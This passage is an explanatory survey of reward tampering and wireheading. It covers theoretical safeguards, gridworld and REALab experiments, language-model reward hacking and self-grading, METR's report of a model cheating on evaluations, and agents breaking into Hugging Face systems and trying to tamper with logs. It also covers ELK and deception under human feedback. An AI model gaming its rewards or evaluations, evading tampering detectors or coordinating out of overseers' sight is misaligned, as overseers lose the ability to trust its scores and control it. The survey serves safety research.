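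*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* restricts the agent's actions instead. The agent may take an action only if the reward it expects to receive equals the reward it would expect from the true utility function, given its beliefs about that function. Everitt and Hutter prove that this removes the incentive to wirehead. Suppose a chess agent could fix its reward at 1 in a lost position. The first prediction would be close to 1, but the second would be well below 1 unless most of the candidate utility functions gave that position a utility of 1. The rule still permits any delusion that keeps the two predictions equal. It also assumes that the predictions agree when the agent is not deluded and that at least one action is permitted.

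### Tampering with the inputs

An agent can also leave the reward function alone and falsify its input, as with a delusion box. If the agent and the reward function share a camera, the agent has some reason to keep the picture accurate, but it loses that reason if they have separate cameras.

A reward function that takes the agent's whole history as input can prevent this in principle. The history shows whether the agent has followed a given deterministic policy so far, so if some such policy reliably does the task, the function can give reward only while the agent follows it. On the grid where the agent can add fake diamonds to its view, the function would reward the agent for going one step up, moving right and then stopping. But a designer who could write such a function would usually find it easier to program the policy directly.

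The more practical remedy, Hibbard's, is to compute rewards from the agent's beliefs, which summarize its history without adding information. The agent may then have a reason to interfere with the predictive model that produces those beliefs. One model might represent 90 percent confidence that the plants are warm as (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained model represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that uses the first number as the confidence in warmth would then reward the agent for believing the plants are cold. An agent that anticipates this may try to preserve its old model or to have the reward function updated along with the new one, but an agent that plans as if its model will never change has no reason to interfere.

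An agent can plan over belief states without being rewarded for what it believes. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes such an agent, which maximizes a reward signal. The agent can take an action called REWIRE, which fixes all its later rewards at a set value. Under the paper's assumptions, rewiring beats every course of action that involves no tampering. The proof also works if the agent plans over histories instead of beliefs, because it depends only on the rewards that follow.

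The safety claims for these remedies rest on assumptions that a real system could violate. The reward function must be private, so that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can read it, the agent might change its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate. Hibbard similarly assumes that the environment can't read the agent's program. For agents that foresee changes to their reward function, those changes must also carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might tamper to learn from the user's reaction. The reward must also depend on the state of the world rather than on which reward function is in force. Even if these assumptions hold, the agent may maximize a badly chosen reward function without tampering.

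*MONA* (2025) uses the same criterion to analyze a training method in which each action maximizes only its immediate reward and an overseer's approval of it. The resulting agent has an incentive to control the current state, the immediate reward and the approval, but not later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to control all of them. The method removes the agent's reason to prepare for tampering several steps ahead, but not its reason to tamper in a single step.

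*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the prospect of tampering affects an ordinary reward maximizer's incentives long before tampering is possible. An agent that expects to control its reward one day has a reason to avoid being switched off before then, and to behave well in the meantime to avoid suspicion. The argument extends Ring and Orseau's point about survival to agents that do not yet have a delusion box. It applies to an agent that values the reward it will receive, but not to one that scores the future with its present reward function, because taking over the reward signal would not in itself gain that agent anything.

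### When people supply the values

If an agent computes utility from people's judgments, it can raise its utility by changing the people. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* prevents this by having the agent use its model to simulate how people as they are now would value possible futures. Making people easier to please later does not change those valuations. But people's values develop, and Hibbard did not want powerful AI systems to keep serving outdated ones, so the agent has to keep relearning them.

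Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, adapts this idea to an agent that learns a model of its own value calculations. At each step the agent computes the discounted utility that followed each of its past actions. It adds these values to its observations, learns a model that predicts them, and takes the action with the highest predicted value. Because it looks only one action ahead, it doesn't have to assume that its program will stay the same, and it can learn that more computing power tends to raise its values. Hibbard compares this to predicting a chess program's rating from the depth of its search.

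It is difficult to decide whose judgment the agent should use. If the people living just before each action judge its results, the agent keeps up with changing values, but Hibbard expects it to have an incentive to alter people so that they rate results more highly. If the people at one common time judge all past actions, the model contains no link between the agent's actions and changes in the judges. But the agent's program moves that common time forward, while the agent chooses actions as if that time were fixed, so it might act to stop the program from moving it.

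Hibbard still uses people as they were just before each action as the judges, but assigns a value of 0 to actions that seem to have made people more generous in their judgments. The agent detects these actions by comparing how people before and after the action value the same events. Suppose people before the action give those events 0.5, and people at three later steps give them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. The differences are −0.1, 0.1 and 0. Hibbard's strictest condition permits no positive difference, so the action gets a value of 0. A looser condition requires only that the differences sum to no more than zero, so the action passes. The remaining condition sets the same limit but gives later differences more weight. The weighted sum is −0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0 × 3 = 0.1, so the action fails.

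Hibbard attributes these differences to the action, but the comparison does not show that the action caused them. If people became more generous for reasons unrelated to the agent, every action in that period could fail the test, including doing nothing, and the agent would learn nothing about which was best. An action that taught people to enjoy music would also fail if it made them value the same events more highly. The penalty applies only to past actions, so it works only if the model generalizes correctly to new ways of influencing people. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that it would, and suggests estimating the probability that it would instead.

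## What have trained agents done when the signal and the task come apart?

Unlike the agents discussed so far, a trained agent has no utility function that someone wrote down. Its designers choose a reward, and reinforcement learning adjusts a neural network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. To see how such an agent behaves, experimenters build environments where it can raise its reward without doing its task, and measure both its reward and its task performance.

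### A bucket over the head

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes an environment similar to the greenhouse. The agent moves around a small grid and waters tomato plants by stepping on their squares. Each tomato has a 3 percent chance of drying out at each step. The reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. On one square, the agent puts a bucket over its head and sees every tomato as watered. A separate performance score, which the agent never receives, counts the tomatoes that are actually watered.

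Agents trained with the A2C and Rainbow algorithms learned to use the bucket instead of watering, which earned them high rewards but meant they performed badly at the task. Leike and colleagues ran each algorithm 20 times, dropped the worst quarter of the runs, and needed considerable tuning to get the agents to maximize the reward at all. The result therefore applies to agents that have become good at getting reward, and is little evidence of how often an untuned agent would find the bucket.

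They also raise the objection that the agent in their test has no way to know that the bucket isn't an ingenious solution, like a sprinkler that waters everything at once. They reply that real designers will misspecify rewards too, and that an agent should follow the spirit of an objective rather than the letter. The reply justifies the test, but the objection still matters for interpreting the result, because an agent that believed it had found a sprinkler would behave just like one that valued only how the plants looked.

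*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration with scaled-down approximations of AIXI, includes a gridworld with a tile that sets all the reward the agent perceives to the maximum. An approximation of AIXI plans with explicit hypotheses about its environment, so it could head for the tile as soon as it was confident enough about what the tile does, as in Ring and Orseau's calculation. The A2C and Rainbow agents, by contrast, had to find the bucket by chance and collect its reward repeatedly before they preferred it.

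### Rewards stored in movable blocks

In most simulations, the reward reaches the agent through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) removed that channel in *REALab*, a DeepMind platform that stores the reward in the distance between two blocks in the agent's 3D world. If the agent pushes one of the blocks, it changes the reward it reads.

*REALab* describes the design, and *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) reports the measurements. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a door is worth 10 and ends the episode. The experimenters counted an episode as tampering if the reward the agent read ever differed from the true reward by more than 10.

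| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Standard, reward from a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |

The standard agent went to the blocks and ignored the apples. The agent with a secure channel had nothing to gain from moving the blocks but disturbed them in 6 percent of episodes, which gives a rough baseline for accidents. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to separate active tampering from a failure to keep the blocks in working order, and recommend this kind of comparison instead. The figures come from only two or three training runs per agent, and the standard agent's tampering rate varied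 by 20 percent between runs.

The penalty is a trained version of the one Mennen thought would have to be perfect. A second network, the detector, learned to recognize tampering and ended the episode when its confidence score was high enough. It caught every episode with tampering when tested on a standard agent it had not been trained on. But an agent trained against the detector eventually learned to disturb the blocks in a way the detector did not recognize, and tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes.

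The approval agents tried to maximize the rating of each action, with no weight on later steps. When the rating was for the action the agent had just taken, the agent collected apples until its route brought it next to a block, then tampered. This fits the earlier analysis of training on immediate approval. The last agent in the table asks for a rating of one action and takes another, drawn independently. If shoving a block adds 5 to the rating, the 5 goes to whichever action the agent asked about, so shoving gains no advantage over other actions. The ratings came from a network trained with secure access to the true reward, and a human judge would be less reliable.

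### Language models in the same gridworlds

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converted the 2017 gridworlds to text and tested four language models on them without further training. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. In the tomato task, the highest possible scores are roughly 55 for plants that look watered and 15 for plants that are watered, so using the bucket can score more than three times as much as watering the plants.

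| Model | Score for looking watered | Score for being watered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

Çağatan and Zhao consider the gaps for the two GPT models consistent with exploiting the observation channel. The gaps are weak evidence of exploitation, because the prompts did not mention tomatoes, rewards or any goal. A model that happened to move onto the bucket square and stayed there for a while would also produce a gap. No model came near the 55 it could have earned by staying on that square.

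Çağatan and Zhao tested whether such failures occur because the prompt doesn't state the goal, using another gridworld, a boat race. The boat earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the clockwise direction, which it can do by completing laps or by moving back and forth over one tile. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had a lap score of −9.06 without a stated goal and 21.96 when the prompt told it to complete laps. The Thinking model scored 48.42 without that instruction. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the prompt is not the main problem, but adding the instruction closed more than half the gap between the two models. The Instruct model's reward without the instruction was also poor (−19.94), so it was hardly exploiting the reward.

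Çağatan and Zhao's training experiments are more informative, because there the reward shaped the behavior. They trained smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the boat race and on a task with a supervisor who is present in half the episodes. The observed reward subtracts 30 points for taking a forbidden shortcut only when the supervisor is present, while the hidden score always subtracts them. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model had an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. Before training, the models did badly on both measures and showed no such gap. If the text version keeps the original point values, the trained model's scores imply that it took the shortcut mainly when the supervisor was absent. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, so a model that also took the shortcut under supervision would lose an average of 15 and could not get an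 observed reward above 35. Çağatan and Zhao stopped the 14-billion-parameter run before it had fully converged.

They attribute the failures to poor exploration, in which the models settle on a rewarding strategy before they find the intended one. Prompts that encouraged exploration, finer-grained feedback on individual steps and a bonus for varied output did not fix the problem. The rewards suggest a simpler explanation. In the boat race, the trained models earned about 22 by moving back and forth, with a lap score near 0. The untrained Thinking model earned 24 with a lap score of 48, so the reward barely distinguishes the two strategies. In the supervisor task, the unsupervised shortcut earns more than the safe path, so even a model that had tried every path would have a reason to take the shortcut.

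### Models that grade themselves

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues tested whether a language model would progress from milder exploits to editing its own reward. They trained it on a series of tasks with increasingly serious loopholes, starting with flattery, and then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. It rewrote that code in well under 1 percent of trials.

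In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) made tampering much easier. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to answer questions and then grade their own answers from 0 to 1. In one condition, this grade was the reward. In a comparison condition, the models still graded themselves with the same prompt, but the reward came from an external score.

When the models summarized news articles, the grades they gave their own summaries exceeded the external score by about 0.92 if the grade was the reward, and by about 0.55 if training ignored the grade. The external score measures word overlap with a reference summary, and a good summary can have little overlap, so the 0.55 is not all overconfidence. The difference between the two conditions is better evidence of how the reward affected the grades, since only the source of the reward changed.

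Higher grades account for only part of that difference, because the summaries were also worse. Llama's summaries scored about 0.05 when the model set its own reward, and about 0.20 when it was trained on the external score and gave no grades. When the grade was the reward, the quality of the summary did not affect it, so nothing in the training kept the summaries good. The outcome depended on the task and the model. The gap between grade and score was only about 0.20 when the models classified film reviews, and Mistral still got 75 percent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

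Africa and Ting used two small models, which could tamper with the signal just by writing a high number. The experiment shows that training on a signal the model controls will raise that signal, but not that a model would seek control it had not been given.

### Systems that exploit their evaluations

More capable systems do look for unintended ways to pass a test. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with 50% success (METR, 2026). METR counts exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using disallowed strategies as cheating. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. In some cases, the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers.

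| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. The evaluators are in a similar position to the greenhouse agent, because their evidence about the model's ability is a score that the model has interfered with. METR published no figure for the cheating rate, and thinks the prompts and task wording can influence the rate. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

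In a much larger incident in July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation of hacking skills broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI to find out why. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026) under the same title, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked throughout the evaluation. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept such cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs.

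Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents seemed to have broken in mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Of these cases, this is the closest to the delusion box, because the agents targeted the process that turned their work into a score. However, it is a single incident, and the 1,200 agents shared information, so they can't be counted as independent observations.

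### Does training on reward make a system value reward?

None of these results shows that a system values its reward. Africa and Ting's training method makes the reason clear. After each answer, it changes the network's weights in proportion to

(R − b) · ∇ log π(a),

where R is the reward, b is a running average of earlier rewards, and the last factor is the direction of change that makes the output a more probable. If b is 0.7 and the model gives itself a grade of 1, the update makes that grade more likely. If it gives itself 0.4, the update makes that grade less likely. After enough updates, the model writes 1. The calculation works the same way whether or not the network represents reward, predicts it or has any preference about it.

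Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made the general argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argued that reward works by "chiseling cognition into the agent's network", not by specifying which outcomes are good, so what the agent comes to value depends on which computations the rewards happened to strengthen. He predicted that deep reinforcement learning would not produce agents that value reward primarily and for its own sake. Suppose a trainer rewards an agent for eating pizza. Turner calls the agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without the pizza to eating the pizza without the reward. The same rewards could instead produce an agent that likes pizza and has the opposite preference.

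The argument does not apply to AIXI, because AIXI's planning formula contains the rewards. Ring and Orseau's conclusion applies to a trained network only if training has produced something that plans in a similar way.

Critics have disputed how widely Turner's claim applies. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a forum question that asks for proofs or experiments, cites the pseudonymous writer gwern, who argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest cases are systems that search through possible futures for the one with the most reward. In 2023, Turner added a note that limits his essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust behavior directly without planning through a model of the environment. Africa and Ting's experiment used one of these methods.

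Another reply is that the two sides mean different things by "target". *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the success metric, which learning uses to adjust an agent, from the target states that the agent acts to bring about. By design, reward is the success metric in all of these experiments. Whether it is also a target state depends on the trained network. The distinction is easiest to apply to an agent that stops learning when it is deployed. METR, for instance, was not training GPT-5.6 Sol, so cheating could not earn the model any training reward. Either it was repeating strategies that training had strengthened, or it had some aim that cheating served, such as passing the test.

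Pretraining poses the most serious difficulty for Turner's prediction. He argued that a network cannot learn to seek reward early in training because it has no concept of reward yet, and that it will have other values by the time it develops one. But language models learn about reward during pretraining, so reinforcement learning can strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. Turner has since given up this argument and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still expects ordinary training not to produce it spontaneously.

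Some critics treat cheating by language models as proof that they pursue reward. Turner answers that nearly all the known cases are unintended solutions to a task, such as a program that returns the expected test results without doing the computation. He also cites the rarity of reward editing in Denison's experiment as evidence for his view. This evidence is limited, because a model might leave its reward code alone out of habit or caution, regardless of what it values. In the Hugging Face incident, agents tried to influence the scorer, which is harder to describe as an unintended solution. However, their attempts don't show whether they were pursuing the score itself or trying to complete an assignment that they equated with the score.

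### Telling score-seeking from a mistaken goal

A good way to test an agent is to change what it believes and then observe what it does, without further training. Suppose the tomato agent can understand messages. The experimenter first convinces it that the bucket waters nothing. If it stays under the bucket, the experimenter also convinces it that a sensor in the soil will determine its score from now on.

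| What guides the agent | After the first message | After both messages |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a high score | Stays under the bucket | Waters the plants |
| Keeping plants watered, with a false belief about the bucket | Waters the plants | Waters the plants |
| Making plants look watered | Stays under the bucket | Stays under the bucket |
| A habit from training | Stays under the bucket | Stays under the bucket |

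An agent with a mistaken world-directed goal changes its behavior when it learns the truth about the world, while an agent that pursues its score changes only when it learns something about the scoring. To distinguish the last two rows, the experimenter could place tinted goggles that also make the plants look watered closer to the agent than the bucket. An agent that values the look of the plants would use the goggles, but an agent acting from habit would walk to the bucket.

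The same test could be run on Africa and Ting's models by telling a model trained on its own grades that an outside examiner will now determine the reward. If the model kept giving itself high grades and writing poor summaries, habit would be the better explanation. But behavior on one task would be limited evidence. Turner would concede being wrong if a system, after ordinary reinforcement learning and without instructions to seek reward, chose a higher reward signal over the task more than 70 percent of the time across varied tasks and also tried to influence the signal itself.

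An agent can also accidentally appear safer than it is. In a gridworld that tests whether an agent resists being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a nearly perfect safety score. Its reasoning showed that it mistook the off switch for an object to collect, and after the shutdown it concluded that it must have picked the object up.

The main difficulty with the most capable models is getting them to believe the messages. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about the evaluation it was in. A score-seeking agent that suspects a test and doubts that the first message is complete may water the plants because it expects the examiner to check them. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior was so overt. It wrote that it might worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehavior, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

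## How can a utility function pick out something in a model not yet learned?

An agent that values warm plants needs a way to find the plants in its model. A designer who wrote the model knows which variable stands for them. But if the agent learned the model from its history, the model may have thousands of unlabeled variables, and the designer had to write the utility function before any of them existed. Binding is the step that matches a description in the utility function to a variable in the learned model.

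Percept-based utility functions don't need this binding step. De Blanc (2011) points out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that the set of possible percept sequences stays the same however much the agent's model changes. A designer who knows the camera knows in advance what a reading of "warm" will look like. Binding is therefore extra work that comes with defining utility over the world. De Blanc thinks it is worth doing, because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those effects.

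### What the designer knows in advance

In the first of three cases Hibbard distinguishes, the designer knows the environment completely, as in chess, and can program both the model and the utility function. In another, the designer knows nothing about the environment and so cannot write a utility function over its states.

The physical world falls between the two. Designers know that it contains people, plants and thermometers, but they can't write out a full model of it. Hibbard proposes putting a specification in the utility function and letting the agent look for something in its model that fits. His example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The specification could include Smith's name and address, a physical description, photographs and recordings.

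The search can fail because nothing in the model fits. If no percept has ever depended on Smith, the agent has no reason to include him in its model. Hibbard says the agent may then fail, or may keep learning to try to find him. He does not say what the agent should do in the meantime, when its utility function cannot assign a value to any of its options.

A description can also fit more than one thing in the agent's model. The description from Hibbard's first example, "the environment variable that is not observed", would match both of the hidden variables in his second. In the John Smith example, the model might contain two men of that name, or one man and a detailed medical file about him. A specification made of text and photographs could fit the file at least as well as the man.

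The match can also change as the agent learns. An early model of the greenhouse might have a single temperature variable, to which the agent binds the description "the temperature of the plants". A later model might separate air temperature from leaf temperature. If the agent then binds the description to air temperature, it will be satisfied with warm air around cold leaves. Hibbard notes that bindings may change, and suspects that people's do too, but gives no rule for telling a correction from a mistake.

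He also doesn't specify the matching algorithm. He assumes that the utility function comes with one, and his proof that the utility is computable requires only that the algorithm always halts, even if it finds no match. For the details he points to research on recognizing people and objects. This assumption is larger than it looks, because a program that recognizes John Smith classifies percepts: it takes an image and returns a label. The agent needs to find the variable in its model that causes such images, and even a perfect face recognizer would give the same answer for Smith and for a good enough photograph of him.

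### A domain that includes every world

A designer could try to avoid binding by assigning a utility in advance to everything the agent might believe. Mennen's functions over programs and actions have this form, since whichever program turns out to be right already has a utility. But the designer still has to write a rule that finds plants in an arbitrary program. One program might store the temperature of the plants as a number, and another might store only the positions and speeds of molecules. Because the rule has to handle every program, the designer faces every binding problem at once. And if the true world is too complex to be one of the programs, the agent will rely on programs that predict its percepts well, but these may not represent the plants correctly.

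Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, use facts about computations as the common domain. Infra-Bayesianism represents an agent's uncertainty with a set of probability distributions and evaluates each policy by the worst of them, much like the pessimistic rule that Wyeth and Hutter study. Each hypothesis covers both the physical state of the universe and the outputs of computations. Physical states may be made of particles in one hypothesis and fields in another, so a utility function over them would have to be rewritten for each. The bridge transform avoids this by determining which computations the universe runs under each hypothesis. The utility function then ranges over the outputs of programs and the facts about those outputs that the universe makes manifest.

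A utility function can be defined in terms of which computations take place. The thousandth digit of pi, for example, is the same in every universe, but it is physically manifest only in a universe where something calculates it. A utility function can depend on whether that calculation happens without mentioning particles or fields, so it remains defined when the agent's model of physics changes.

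A comment under *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* describes this as solving the problem by asserting that one ontology is correct. That seems right, and it is not necessarily a criticism, because any utility function needs a domain. But the designer now has to specify which computations amount to warm plants. Someone who thinks minds are computations might accept this for people, although it is harder to see what computation a tomato plant is.

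The theory also requires utility to be monotonic, meaning that it never decreases when the universe runs more computations. This is because a hypothesis can imply that the universe runs a certain computation but leaves open that it runs others. An agent that plans for the worst case would therefore have to assume that any computation it dislikes is running no matter what it does, so the dislike could not affect its choices.

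Suppose one universe runs nothing of interest and has a utility of 0, and another runs only a simulation of a person in agony. Most people would give the second universe a negative utility, but monotonicity requires its utility to be at least 0. The agent can still prefer a happy life to a miserable one, but it can't consider any life worse than no life. This is the strongest objection to the theory as an account of what people value.

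### Learning the utility from evidence

Another strategy treats the utility function as something the agent has to find out. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed giving the agent a pool of candidate utility functions and a rule, P(U | h), for how probable each candidate is given a history h. The agent then chooses the action a with the largest value of

Σ P(h | a) · Σ P(U | h) · U(h),

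where the outer sum runs over the complete histories that might follow and the inner sum runs over the candidates.

Suppose the greenhouse agent doesn't know whether its owner wants the plants warm or dry, and considers the two equally probable. Heating has a utility of 0.8 if the owner wants warmth and 0.3 if the owner wants dryness. Opening the vents has a utility of 0.2 if the owner wants warmth and 0.7 if the owner wants dryness. Heating is better at first, with an expected utility of 0.55 against 0.45. Then the agent finds a note that reads "keep them dry", which is nine times as likely if the owner wants dryness as if the owner wants warmth. The probabilities of warmth and dryness become 0.1 and 0.9. The expected utility of heating falls to 0.35 and that of venting rises to 0.65, so the agent opens the vents.

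The change of plan depends on the factor of nine, which expresses an assumption about how owners' notes relate to what owners want. Dewey's formula allows for such assumptions but doesn't supply them. Binding also remains a problem. The candidates are functions of histories, so the formula never refers to plants. But a designer who wants "the plants are dry" among the candidates has to construct it, and the practical way is to average a utility over the states of a model. The designer must then identify the states in which the plants are dry.

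The agent might also manipulate what it learns, as a child might by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, reports that this problem can be fully solved when the agent uses probability distributions over utility functions, but concedes that nobody yet knows how to build general agents with the required features.

### Carrying a utility from an old model to a new one

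De Blanc starts from a model that the designer understands. The designer writes a utility function for the model's states, and the agent later replaces the model with a better one. The utility function is still defined over the old model's states, a difficulty De Blanc calls an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent taught classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its utility function defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, and its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects.

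His solution is to look for a map φ from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. If U is the old utility function, the new one is U(φ(s)). Suppose the old model of the greenhouse has two states, cold with a utility of 0 and warm with a utility of 1, and the new model adds a third, mild. The map may be uncertain. If it sends mild to warm with probability 0.7 and to cold with probability 0.3, the utility of mild is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

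De Blanc chooses the map by how well the two models can simulate each other. Translating a new state into the old model, applying an action there, and translating the result back with a second map should give roughly what the new model predicts for that action. The same should hold when starting from the old model, and corresponding states should produce similar percepts. The algorithm searches for the pair of maps that minimizes the sum of all the discrepancies.

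He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The best map in ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and split the new middle position about evenly between the two inner positions of the old one. The new utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, so the agent still wants to stand at the right end.

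The corridor is an easy case because the agent can see when it has reached its goal. A goal that the agent can't see gives a worse result. Suppose the old model of the greenhouse has the states cold and warm, and the thermometer is always accurate. To keep the transitions simple, suppose also that the agent can only watch and that neither state ever changes. The agent then learns of a third state, in which the plants are cold but a picture makes the thermometer read "warm". In the old model, cold plants never give a reading of "warm", so mapping the new state to cold would make a very bad prediction. The map with the smallest total discrepancy sends it to warm with certainty:

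| State in the new model | Reading | Old state it maps to | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants cold | "Cold" | Cold | 0 |
| Plants warm | "Warm" | Warm | 1 |
| Plants cold behind a picture | "Warm" | Warm | 1 |

The agent has learned exactly what the picture does, and its translated utility function counts the picture as a success. The old function was about plants, but the old model did not distinguish plants from readings, so a criterion based on prediction gave no basis for choosing the plants. The designer could prevent this by starting from an old model that includes pictures, but would still have to foresee every other way of producing a misleading thermometer reading.

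De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and does not claim to have solved the problem. He defines the method only for models with finitely many states and a fixed set of actions and percepts, and says it is not tractable for large models.

### The teacher has only observations

A designer who can't describe warm plants could show examples instead. People would label some situations "warm" and others "cold", and an algorithm would search the learned model for a variable that fits the labels. But the labelers are in much the same position as the agent, because they judge the plants by what they can see.

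Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, describes an AI system that tries to learn a person's values by showing pictures of possible worlds and asking the person to rank them. Some of these worlds include a genocide in a distant country. The person usually doesn't notice it in the pictures and ranks a world low only when mass graves appear in the news. The system may learn from these rankings that the person prefers genocides to stay out of the news.

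Wentworth treats the person as an agent whose utility depends on hidden variables in the person's own model of the world. When the person ranks pictures, the rankings reveal only an estimate of that utility based on the pictures. A system that learns to maximize this estimate can do as well by producing a misleading picture as by improving the world.

Having the person rank the system's possible actions instead doesn't help much, because they would have to predict what each action leads to, which takes knowledge and computing power that people lack. Some actions wouldn't even fit into the person's model, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fit into a premodern one. Watching how the person behaves can also miss some of what they care about. Someone may care about the happiness of strangers they can never affect, and their choices would be the same if they didn't care.

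Wentworth argues that telling the system to maximize the true utility instead of the estimate may not work, because there may be no true utility. For example, a person may want ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, but ghosts don't exist. A system that plans with the person's model may make bad predictions, while a better model may lack the variables that the person's utility function takes as inputs. Wentworth's "pointers problem" is the task of finding which variables, if any, in the world or in another model correspond to the person's variables. Binding needs only the correspondence between models, and what either model's variables stand for can be left to theories of reference.

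### Translating the model or simulating the person

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, describes the same difficulty for trained networks. One network, the predictor, forecasts what security cameras will show after a given series of actions. Some series of actions tamper with the cameras, and the predictor may well represent the tampering internally because that helps it forecast the video. A second network, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. People train the reporter on cases where they believe they know the answer.

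Training could produce a direct translator, which finds the part of the predictor's state that represents the diamond and reports it. It could also produce a human simulator. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes this reporter in terms of two models, the predictor's and a person's. It translates the predicted observations into the person's model and then works out what the person would infer from them. The greenhouse version looks like this:

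| Situation | Label from a person watching the camera | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer uncovered, plants warm | Warm | Warm | Warm |
| Thermometer uncovered, plants cold | Cold | Cold | Cold |
| Picture over the thermometer, plants cold | Warm | Cold | Warm |

If the training data contain only the first two situations, both reporters fit perfectly. If the third is included by mistake, with the label a fooled person would give it, the human simulator fits better.

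The trainers could cover some thermometers themselves and label those cases correctly. That would rule out a reporter that simulates an unsuspecting person, but not one that simulates a person who knows about pictures. The second reporter would still fail on any tampering the trainers couldn't recognize. Better-informed trainers make such cases rarer, but a powerful predictor may represent things none of them would understand.

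ARC's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal that starts from pairs of worlds with identical video, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both worlds, but a direct translator does not, so trainers could reward reporters whose answers depend on what is actually happening. But the trainers can't check whether the answers depend on the right thing. A reporter whose answers varied with the color of the thief's shoes would also be rewarded.

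ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes examining how a prediction comes about, to distinguish cases where the predictor expects the diamond to stay in the vault from cases where it expects tampering to make the diamond appear to stay. In ordinary cases, a forecast of "warm" depends on the temperature of the plants. If it depends on a picture instead, a detector could flag the forecast without knowing which variable represents the plants. This requires less than a full translation, but a new kind of heater could also trigger the detector.

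### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what a standard training method learns from such people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of runs by an AI system, and an algorithm infers from the comparisons how much each run is worth. Lang and colleagues assume that the person sees only an observation o(s) of a run s and has a belief B(s′ | o) about which run s′ produced it. The person then prefers one run to another with a probability that increases with the difference in their expected value. The algorithm wrongly assumes that the person saw everything, so instead of the true value G(s) it learns

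G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′),

which is how good the run looks.

Suppose the person sees only the greenhouse thermometer and believes every reading. Heating then looks worth 0.8 and covering the thermometer looks worth 1, so the trained system covers it. The system still does this if the person is suspicious and thinks any "warm" reading has a 0.1 probability of being a picture placed over the thermometer while the plants are cold. Each "warm" reading then looks worth 0.9, so covering the thermometer looks worth 0.9 and heating looks worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

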